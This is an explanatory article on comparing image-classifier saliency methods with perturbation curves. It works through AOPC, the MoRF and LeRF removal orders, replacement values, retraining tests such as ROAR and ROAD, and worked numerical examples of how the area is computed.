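# Comparing saliency methods by the area over the perturbation curve: what the mean and standard deviation show and hide

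## Saliency maps and the test of removing pixels

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on its list, such as "husky" or "wolf". A saliency map is a second picture, laid out like the first, that shows how much each pixel mattered to one of those scores. Researchers have devised many methods for drawing these maps, and the maps often disagree. A common way to choose between methods is to remove pixels in the order the map ranks them and plot how quickly the score falls. Papers average the area over this curve across many images and report the mean, often with a standard deviation.

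A saliency method is a procedure that produces a saliency map for an image. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) define the method as a function H that gives each pixel p of an image x the value h_p = H(x, f, p), where f is the classifier. The map is the set of all these values. They call it a heatmap, and other papers call it an attribution map or importance map. The values apply only to that image and that classifier. They show where the evidence lies but not what it is. As *CE-FAM* (2025) points out, the user still has to interpret the highlighted region.

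The model score is the number that the classifier gives to the class under study, usually a probability. A network first produces a raw number S_c for each class c, and a final step called softmax turns these into probabilities, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), which add up to one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated artificial images by maximizing the raw number for one class. They didn't use the probability because it can also rise when the raw numbers for other classes fall. Similarly, removing pixels may lower the probability of "husky" because evidence for a husky has gone, or because the rest of the picture looks more like a wolf.

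### The methods that later experiments compare

Most comparisons draw on the same few families.

- The gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and keeps its absolute size, so a pixel ranks high if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot.
- Gradient times input multiplies the signed derivative by the pixel's own value. According to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, its inventors wanted sharper maps.
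- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the derivative along a straight path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image, then multiplies by the difference between the two. The pixel values add up to the difference in score between the two images.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score at the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, roughly in proportion to what each unit contributed. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same on the way down to the pixels.
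- Grad-CAM uses the gradients that flow into the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a small grid of pattern detections. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the result as a coarse map of the important regions.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, greys out random sets of patches and fits a simple linear model to the scores that come back.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature an importance value based on its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory: the average change in the score when the feature joins a group of the others.
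- RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covers the image with thousands of random masks and adds the masks up, each weighted by the score that the classifier gave to the masked picture.

The list has aged slowly. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still compares gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM, LIME and a version of SHAP.

Two saliency methods can rank the same inputs in opposite order and both be correct. Ancona and colleagues show this with an investor whose capital in ten years will be C = 1.05a + 10b, where a and b are the sums placed in two investments. The investor has put 100,000 dollars into a and 1,000 into b. The gradient is 1.05 for a and 10 for b, so b ranks higher. Gradient times input gives 105,000 for a and 10,000 for b, so a ranks higher. The gradient is suited to deciding where to invest the next dollar, while the product shows how much of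 the capital came from each investment. Removing pixels from an image is much closer to asking where the capital came from. A removal test therefore favours methods built to answer that question, and Samek and colleagues acknowledge in their 2015 paper that gradient maps address a slightly different problem from the one their test measures.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Judging several saliency maps of the same photograph by how sensible they look measures plausibility, when the property that matters is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks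 when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because a sensible-looking highlight goes with a correct answer, but the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier reached that answer.

An explanation can also be faithful and look wrong, as an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. When it misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf, a faithful map had to mark the snow, even though most people would have marked the dog. The experimenters showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who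 named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, but the maps were useful because they did not match what a person would look at.

Ribeiro and colleagues knew the right answer because they had planted the flaw themselves, but nobody knows it for an ordinary network. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) write in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that collecting correct explanations for comparison is generally impossible, because the expert who drew them would already have to understand how the network decides. Jacovi and Goldberg add that anyone who understood this would not need the explanation.

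The usual substitute is a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier may detect cows by the grass and cars by the road, so a score based on boxes would penalise a map that correctly marks the grass. Bach and colleagues found that blank areas can also be evidence. A handwritten 4 differs from a 9 largely by the gap at the top, which an outline of the digit leaves out.

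Sundararajan and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether a strange-looking map was the fault of the model or of the saliency method. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging maps by eye favours those that match the viewer's expectations over those that are faithful to the network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still gives the same reason for relying on indirect measures, which is that nobody can observe the decision process directly. It adds that these measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

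### The removal test

The removal test is one such indirect measure. It treats the map as a testable claim about which pixels matter most to the score. If the claim is right, removing those pixels should lower the score most.

The procedure needs only the classifier, the image and the map. The experimenter ranks the pixels by their values in the map, replaces the top few with something uninformative, runs the classifier on the altered image and records the model score. The experimenter then repeats these steps with the next few pixels in the ranking. The test uses only the ranking, so two maps that order the pixels the same way produce the same curve, even if their values are very different.

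Three orders of removal matter in what follows:

- MoRF, for "most relevant first", starts with the pixels that the map values most. A good map makes the score fall early and steeply.
- LeRF, for "least relevant first", starts at the other end. A good map leaves the score almost untouched for as long as possible.
- Random ordering ignores the map. It shows how much the score falls merely because the picture is losing pixels, and a saliency method that cannot beat it has found nothing of use to the test.

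*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) names MoRF and LeRF as the two most common strategies for testing faithfulness. Papers do not give them equal space; *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), for instance, uses MoRF throughout its main analysis and covers LeRF in an appendix. Some papers measure "deletion" and "insertion" instead, and *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that MoRF and LeRF results can be converted to these measures.

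An example from Ancona and colleagues shows how the test can correct or complicate a judgement made by eye. They drew two maps for a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high values to the empty space in the middle, which seems a good reason to call the digit a zero. Occlusion, which blanks one pixel at a time and records the change in the score, gave a more scattered map that did not highlight the middle. A viewer would probably prefer integrated gradients. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in each map's order, however, the score changed faster at first with the occlusion map, and integrated gradients overtook it only after about 20 pixels. They attribute this to the pixels in the middle, which matter little individually but a good deal when many are removed together.

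The whole test assumes that a pixel's contribution does not depend on which other pixels are still there, because a ranking gives each pixel one fixed place. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it, though they accept that saliency maps can be faithful in some circumstances. They also argue for measuring how faithful a method is rather than judging it faithful or not, since any simplified account of a network will fail on some input. An area under or over a curve is at least a graded measure.

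Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more damaging objection in 2017. The score may fall simply because a photograph with a few hundred pixels missing looks unlike anything in the network's training data. Removing pixels in random order only partly controls for this, because scattered holes and a solid hole over the dog's face differ from the training images in different ways. How serious the objection is depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

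### From flipped digits to colour photographs

Bach and colleagues introduced the test in July 2015, in the same paper as LRP, and called it pixel flipping. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, where choosing a replacement value for a removed pixel was easy because nearly every pixel is either black or white. They stored white as −1 and black as +1, and removed a pixel by multiplying it by −1, which switched it from one color to the other.

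The network classified the digits with 99.2% accuracy. Bach and colleagues took 1,011 threes and 983 fours from the test set, computed an LRP map for each, and flipped the pixels with the highest positive values first. The average score for the correct digit fell sharply. When they started with pixels with values close to zero, the score fell very slowly. They repeated the comparison over all ten digits and added a curve for pixels picked at random. In a separate run, they flipped only high-valued pixels outside the digit, and the threes turned into eights because ink had filled the gaps on the left side that distinguish the two. Judged against an outline of the digit, those pixels would have counted as mistakes in the map.

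This was good evidence that LRP's ranking of pixels was related to that network's predictions. The experiment did not yet compare saliency methods, because every map came from LRP and only the order of flipping changed. Bach and colleagues offered the method as "a starting point". They expected digits to favour it slightly, because people and networks probably recognise digits in similar ways. They expected photographs to be harder, because a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

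Two months later, Samek and colleagues applied the test to colour photographs, replacing small square regions with random values instead of flipping single pixels. They compared LRP with two other methods and a random ordering. Their paper introduced the name MoRF and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the drop in model score averaged over the removal steps and then over the images. Under MoRF, a higher AOPC is better.

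### How the results appear in print

Papers on saliency methods seldom show the curves of individual images. They usually give a table with one row per method, listing the mean over all test images and, in brackets, the standard deviation. The numbers below come from an imaginary test on 1,000 photographs.

| Method | AOPC under MoRF: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.21 (0.15) |
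| Gradient | 0.28 (0.19) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 (0.21) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.41 (0.22) |
| LRP | 0.44 (0.23) |

LRP has the highest mean, 0.03 above integrated gradients, but the standard deviations in brackets are more than seven times as large as that gap. Some readers may conclude that the lead is noise, while others may look only at the means and call LRP the better method. What can a reader learn about the methods and the images from these means and standard deviations? Reducing a thousand curves to two numbers hides how LRP's lead is spread across the photographs. LRP may have won by a little on almost every photograph, or by a lot on a few dozen while losing on most of the rest.

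## Producing the perturbation curve: order, step size and replacement values

Each mean in a table of results is computed from a set of curves, one per photograph. To produce a curve, the experimenter chooses how much of the photograph to remove at each step, when to stop, which score to record and what replacement values to use. Papers differ on all of these settings, and the choice of replacement values alone can change which saliency method ranks first.

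### The procedure and its settings

Let x be the photograph and f(x) the model score. The saliency map supplies the places to remove in MoRF order, r₁, r₂, …, r_L. Samek and colleagues write the removal as a recursion. It starts from x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and at each step k from 1 to L,

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_k),

where g overwrites the place r_k and leaves the rest of the image alone. The curve plots f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) against k. Removals accumulate, so the image at step 50 lacks all of the first 50 places. The order comes from the map of the intact photograph and stays fixed, even though a new map drawn halfway through might rank the remaining places differently. Repeating this for every test image and averaging the scores at each step gives the mean curve.

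A place may be a single pixel or a larger region. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) uses the name "pixel flipping" for single pixels and "region perturbation" for regions. Removing one pixel from a photograph hides little, because its neighbours usually have almost the same colour. Removing a region hides more, but it also hides differences between maps that disagree only on fine detail. Regions also require fewer runs of the classifier. Removing every pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph one at a time would take 50,176 runs.

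Few experimenters perturb the whole image. Samek and colleagues stopped after about a sixth of it, because they cared only about the order of the important regions. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a much longer run, with 128 evenly spaced levels up to 90% of the pixels. The long run suits its LeRF order, in which the important pixels are replaced last. Under MoRF, most of the curve would come from images that had already lost their important pixels.

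The recorded score may be the probability or the logit, the raw number before softmax. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses the probability, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses the logit. Some papers instead record accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure even for a linear model, because a map explains the score of one class and accuracy depends on the scores of all classes. Suppose pixel A adds 5 points to both "husky" and "wolf", while pixel B adds 2 points to "husky" alone. A correct map for "husky" ranks A above B, but accuracy depends on the husky's lead over the wolf, which falls by 2 points when B is removed and doesn't change when A is removed.

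The experimenter must also decide which class to follow when the classifier is wrong. Samek and colleagues followed the predicted class, so their test needs no labels. If the experimenter followed the true class on a misclassified photograph, the curve would start at a low score and could fall only a little further. *What Pixels Are Enough?* avoids the problem by keeping only correctly classified images, but it therefore never tests the maps on errors, where people may need them most.

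### The 2015 experiment

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet competition set, which mostly shows objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They used existing classifiers unchanged. They divided each image into non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the picture, and removed 100 squares, or 15.7%, in order of relevance. They replaced every pixel in a removed square with a random value from a uniform distribution. Because one random fill might be unusually harmful or harmless, they repeated the process 10 times. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores, so they used only 5,040 images from each collection.

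They chose random values because they defined a highly relevant region as one where replacing the content in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They also did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information.

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with the gradient method, which they call sensitivity analysis, and with deconvolution, which sends the network's activity backwards to the pixels while discarding negative signals. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat random ordering. The gradient method came last, with an AOPC below that of random ordering on SUN397 but above it on MIT Places, at least in the early steps.

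The same classifier, trained on MIT Places, produced both of these results. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the SUN397 photographs, which differ from the training images. For these photographs, they argue, a gradient describes how the score varies in a small neighbourhood where the network has not been properly trained. They also found smaller gaps between the methods and random ordering on the two scene collections than on ImageNet. In a cluttered scene there is evidence almost everywhere, so a random square often contains some of it.

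All five authors had also worked on the paper that introduced LRP, so the same people developed both the winning method and the test. They reply, correctly, that the test depends only on the ranking of regions, not on LRP's rule that the total score must be preserved from layer to layer. But the experiment used only one kind of replacement, and later work shows that results can depend heavily on that choice.

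### Why the score may fall for the wrong reason

An image unlike those in the training data (an out-of-distribution input) may score low merely because it looks strange, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected.

The size of this effect is clearest in an experiment by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet test image with the mean colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new copies of the network on images altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network could not use it.

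Wang and Wang show that this harm lowers the curve more for some saliency methods than for others, so it can change their ranking. They tested six methods on ImageNet with VGG-16, another standard classifier, and found that removing pixels at random initially lowered the score faster than removing them in Grad-CAM's order. The methods that did best, including the plain gradient, picked isolated pixels scattered over the image, as random removal does, while Grad-CAM picked connected patches.

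Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removed them in random order, to separate the effect of the holes' location from that of their shape. The score fell faster than with either Grad-CAM or random removal alone, and the advantage was largest when about half of the chosen pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM had therefore found a useful area, but removing solid patches was less disruptive than removing scattered dots in the same area. Removing fixed squares, as Samek and colleagues did, reduces this bias because every hole has the same basic shape, but one method's squares may still lie side by side while another's are spread out.

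### The same maps with eleven replacements

The replacement value determines both how strange the altered picture looks and how much information really leaves it. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* had already reported that seemingly neutral replacement images affect the outcome. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, carried out a much broader comparison. They computed maps with more than 15 saliency methods for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 validation images, and repeated the deletion test with different replacements. They considered eleven, which they sort into four groups:

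- Noise, drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution.
- A single value, such as zero, the mean or median colour of the dataset, or a random colour.
- Material from the image itself, such as its average colour or its own pixels in shuffled order.
- Spectral changes, which break the image into waves of different frequencies and scramble either their strengths or their positions.

The ranking of the saliency methods under deletion changed greatly with the replacement. Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could pick a replacement to favour a particular method. They found the same instability with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, using nine replacements and 6,000 maps.

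A linear model shows why this happens. Let black be 0 and white 1, and let the score be the sum of each pixel's value x_i times a weight w_i. Replacing pixel i with the value c then lowers the score by w_i(x_i − c). Suppose pixel A has weight 4 and value 0.5, and pixel B has weight 2 and value 0.9. Painting them black lowers the score by 2 for A and 1.8 for B, so a good map should rank A first. If they are painted mid-grey instead (c = 0.5), the score falls by 0 for A and 0.8 for B, so a good map of the same model and image should rank B first.

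Picard and colleagues prove a version of this for named methods. With zero as the replacement, ranking pixels by w_i x_i gives the best possible deletion score for a linear model, and gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion all rank them this way. If the experimenter instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, they conclude that the plain gradient is optimal, since it ranks pixels by w_i. Their proof has a sign error. Noise that averages 0.5 raises the score by w_i/2 on average, so the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the smallest weights, which reverses the gradient's order. The main point still holds, because the best order depends on w_i x_i when pixels are set to zero and on w_i alone when noise is added.

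Insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most relevant pixels first, gave much steadier rankings across 14,000 maps for the ResNet50. Picard and colleagues do not take this as a sign of quality. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly ordinary. Insertion may be stable mainly because it rewards any map that brings the image closer to the training distribution in a few steps. A combined score, insertion minus deletion, also changed with the replacement value.

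They then judged each replacement by how far it lowers the network's raw scores, as a measure of information removed, and by how close it keeps the image to the training distribution. None of the standard replacements did well on both, and those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training distribution. With some replacements, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image that contained nothing else, so it did not treat them as empty.

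Their remedy is to build a replacement image for each network. They fix the strength of every spatial frequency at the dataset's average, r, and adjust only the phases φ, which set where the waves fall, to minimise

‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²,

where F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into an image and f_ℓ gives the activity in the layer just before the last. The result is a textured picture that leaves this layer as close to silent as the optimiser can manage. It removed more information than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training distribution.

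That is evidence of a better compromise, but it does not show that the resulting ranking of saliency methods is correct. The optimiser may also miss the best solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Each network needs its own image, so scores from two networks are based on different replacement values. An image that is neutral as a whole may also not be neutral when a piece of it replaces part of a dog in another image.

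### Hiding the hole

Other remedies try to make the gap look more natural, and blurring takes the least computation. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* notes that zeros can create unnatural black patches, while a blur preserves the image's coarse structure but still shifts its statistics. Blurring also leaves some evidence in the image. In the husky and wolf experiment described earlier, blurred snow would still be a white expanse at the bottom of the picture, and the classifier could respond to it.

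Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. It is slower because the model has to generate new content at each step for each image and saliency method. Picard and colleagues raise a more serious objection with the same husky. If a correct map marks the snow and the experimenter removes it, the generative model paints it back from the surrounding snow, so the score doesn't fall and the correct map gets a bad result. If another map marks the dog, the model may replace the dog with more snow. In another example, a random selection of pixels and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstruction, and so to the same deletion score, which means the test was partly measuring how well the inpainting model fills gaps.

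Taking the replacement pixels from a second real photograph would avoid invented content. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which deals with classifiers that detect AI-made images, suggests replacing a region with the pixels at the same location in a paired source image. This works for edited pictures when the original exists, but an ordinary photograph of a dog has no matching photograph without the dog.

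Vision transformers process an image as separate patches, so an experimenter can withhold a patch from the network by masking the attention to it, instead of replacing its pixels. Picard and colleagues, citing work by Jain and colleagues, call removal "slightly better posed" for these networks. Masking adds almost no computation, but it can only remove whole patches and does not apply to convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. A transformer trained only on complete images may still behave oddly on incomplete ones.

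### Retraining the classifier

Hooker and colleagues instead adapted the network to the damaged images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch at each level. A good saliency method should make the new network's accuracy fall quickly. They trained five networks for each setting because training involves chance. The ± 0.13 in a result such as 63.53 ± 0.13 therefore describes variation between training runs, not between images.

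On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) all did worse than random ordering at every level, although these familiar methods had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

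ROAR requires a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets, including those for a companion test that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports using ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, because of the computation required.

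The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the maps explain. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) warns that this mismatch can produce misleading comparisons. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of a guide to a dataset's key features, whereas AOPC measures one particular model. Hooker and colleagues admit the mismatch but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also concede that redundancy can hide importance, because if two regions hold the same evidence, accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

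Their own demonstration on artificial data illustrates the difference. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the twelve uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while a retrained model's did not. They present this as a failure of testing without retraining. But all 16 features in their formula share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the others, so the original model probably did depend on them. If so, removal without retraining correctly detected that dependence, while ROAR correctly found that the features carried no information about the answer.

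Retraining creates a further problem, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* traces to the shape of the removed regions. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map marks the object, the experimenter blanks it out, and the retrained network learns to read the answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the good map scores badly. To measure this effect on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a network on the shapes of the removed regions alone. For one saliency method, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

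They responded with ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. When a fixed colour replaced the pixels, the correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings was about zero. With ROAD, it rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, they dropped it, and the time to evaluate one method fell from 3,903 seconds to 33.

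However, two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished saliency maps before running the tests. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more informative about how the network decides. Yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. They attribute the gain to the shape of the removed regions. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with half of each image removed as random single pixels, but only 28% with half removed as one random rectangle.

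Retraining thus reverses the bias that Wang and Wang found. Scattered dots disrupt an unchanged network most, but a network retrained on dotted images learns to classify them despite the dots, so solid blocks become more disruptive. The lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come partly from the shape of their maps, since Hooker and colleagues observed that both tend to remove whole objects.

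### Changing every pixel slightly

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) avoid making holes in the image by using an adversarial perturbation, a change that makes a network misclassify an image but is too small for a person to notice. It raises or lowers each colour value by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction does most harm to the prediction according to the gradient. They start from the fully perturbed image and restore the original pixels in the order of the saliency map, so a good map should bring the probability back quickly.

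They compared 16 maps, including two controls that a sound test should rank lowest: random values and a simple edge detector. Their test ranked the random map last in all 15 combinations of dataset and network, while deletion did so in only two. On average, deletion gave the random map a slightly better score than Grad-CAM. Their curves were also much smoother, with the probability rising or holding steady in 97% of steps, compared with about 65% for deletion and insertion. The test takes little extra work, although the experimenter needs access to the network's gradients and has to skip images on which the attack fails.

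SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first and the plain gradient second. The design of the test makes this result likely. If g_i is the gradient of the network's error at pixel i, a change of size ε in the harmful direction raises the error by about ε|g_i|. Restoring the pixels with the largest gradients first is therefore close to optimal, whatever the network relied on to recognise the object. The dog also remains fully visible throughout. The test measures how strongly the score reacts to tiny changes, much as the gradient in the investment example shows where the next dollar would earn most. It is a poor guide to which parts of the photograph produced the score.

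## Computing the area, and the variants in use

The formula for AOPC, the average drop in the model score, comes from Samek and colleagues:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩_{p(x)}

Here f(x⁽⁰⁾) is the score of the intact image and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the score after k removals in MoRF order, so the expression in square brackets is the drop in score at step k. L is the last step, so the curve has L + 1 points, including the starting point. The angle brackets denote the mean over images x drawn from the distribution p(x). Averaging the curves and then computing the area gives the same mean as computing an area for each image and then averaging, but a standard deviation across images requires the per-image areas.

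### A calculation by hand

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a model small enough to work through on paper:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

All four inputs equal 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. Each input's contribution is then its weight, so a perfect map ranks x₄ first, followed by x₂, x₁ and x₃.

| Step k | Input removed | Score | Drop from the start |
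|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | x₄ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | x₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | x₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | x₃ | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The drops add up to 3.0. Samek's formula divides this by L + 1 = 5 and gives an AOPC of 0.60. Edin and colleagues report 0.75 for the same model and order, because they start the sum at step 1 and divide by the 4 steps. The starting point always has a drop of zero, so including it lowers the average without adding information about the map.

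Both conventions are in current use. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of steps. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a widely used benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, divides by the number of steps plus one.

Multiplying a value in Samek's convention by (L + 1)/L converts it to the other convention. This adds only 1% with the 100 steps of the 2015 experiment, but 10% with 10 steps. If the 0.41 for integrated gradients in the imaginary table came from a test with 10 steps and a divisor of 11, dividing by 10 would have given 0.45, which is higher than LRP's 0.44. The divisor is the same for every method within one paper, so it cannot change their order, but a reader who compares values from two papers has to check it first.

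### Area over and area under

Because f(x⁽⁰⁾) is the same at every step, it can come out of the sum. For one image,

AOPC = f(x⁽⁰⁾) − 1/(L + 1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} f(x⁽ᵏ⁾),

which is the starting score minus the mean height of the curve. In the example the heights are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, their mean is 0.40, and 1.0 − 0.40 = 0.60.

The mean height is the area under the curve on a horizontal axis that runs from 0 to 1. Petsiuk and colleagues report this area as their deletion score, and *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses it under the name PF-AUC, for "pixel-flipping". A lower area is better. The starting score depends on the image and the classifier but not on the saliency map, so AOPC and deletion AUC always rank two methods the same way if both are tested with the same model, images, replacement values and steps. The standard deviations of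 the two measures can still differ, because starting scores vary from image to image.

Software usually computes the area by joining the points with straight lines and adding up the trapezoids underneath, which gives the first and last points half the weight of the others. In the example, the area under the curve becomes 0.375 and the area over it 0.625, a third value for the same five points. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show that this weighting cannot affect the ranking if the experimenter removes everything. Every removal order then starts with the same intact input and ends with the same fully replaced one, so the weighting changes the area by the same amount for every method.

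Samek and colleagues used noise and stopped early, while Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero until none were left, so no formula converts the AOPC published for the first experiment into the deletion AUC published for the second. The area is easier to picture when the run continues through every pixel. Hama and colleagues obtained a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, which they took to mean that about 27% of the pixels had to be removed before the classifier stopped recognizing the bird. This interpretation fits a curve that stays high and then collapses, but a curve with a very different shape can have the same area.

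### Where the run stops

Stopping the example after one, two, three or four steps gives an AOPC of 0.20, 0.37, 0.50 or 0.60. The average grows because each new drop is larger than the average of the earlier ones, which is true of any curve that keeps falling. An AOPC is therefore hard to interpret without its L, and Samek and colleagues plotted AOPC against L instead of quoting one value.

The stopping point can also change which method scores higher. Take two imperfect maps of f₁. Map A ranks the inputs x₄, x₃, x₁, x₂, so its drops are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Map B ranks them x₂, x₁, x₄, x₃, so its drops are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. After two steps, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.27, because A ranks the most important input first. After four steps, B scores 0.54 and A scores 0.52, because A ranks the second most important input last.

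With a run of three steps, the result depends on how the points are weighted. The plain average is higher for B (0.425) than for A (0.40), but the trapezoidal rule gives both maps 0.417. The two methods disagree because the maps now differ at the last point, which the trapezoidal rule counts at half weight.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, stop after perturbing 15% of the pixels, as in the 2015 experiment, to limit the influence of images unlike the training data. Their curves therefore do not test how a method ranks the remaining 85%.

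### The other areas in use

Several other measures come from the same kind of curve. The table gives their values for f₁ with the perfect map, using plain averages over all five points and zero as the replacement value.

| Measure | Value for f₁ | Better | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC under MoRF | 0.60 | higher | Whether the score falls quickly without the top-ranked pixels |
| AOPC under LeRF | 0.40 | lower | Whether the score survives the loss of the bottom-ranked pixels |
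| Area between the curves (ABPC) | 0.20 | higher | Whether the map separates pixels that matter from pixels that do not |
| Deletion AUC | 0.40 | lower | The same as AOPC under MoRF |
| Insertion AUC | 0.60 | higher | Whether a few top-ranked pixels bring the score back |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.20 | higher | Whether the top-ranked pixels are both needed and enough |
| Comprehensiveness (text) | 0.60 | higher | Whether the classifier needs the top-ranked words |
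| Sufficiency (text) | 0.40 | lower | Whether the top-ranked words are enough by themselves |

For LeRF, the experimenter removes x₃, x₁, x₂ and x₄ in turn. The drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.40 over the five points, counting the zero drop at the start. ABPC is the average height of the LeRF curve minus that of the MoRF curve, or 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. It also equals the MoRF AOPC minus the LeRF AOPC, because the starting score cancels.

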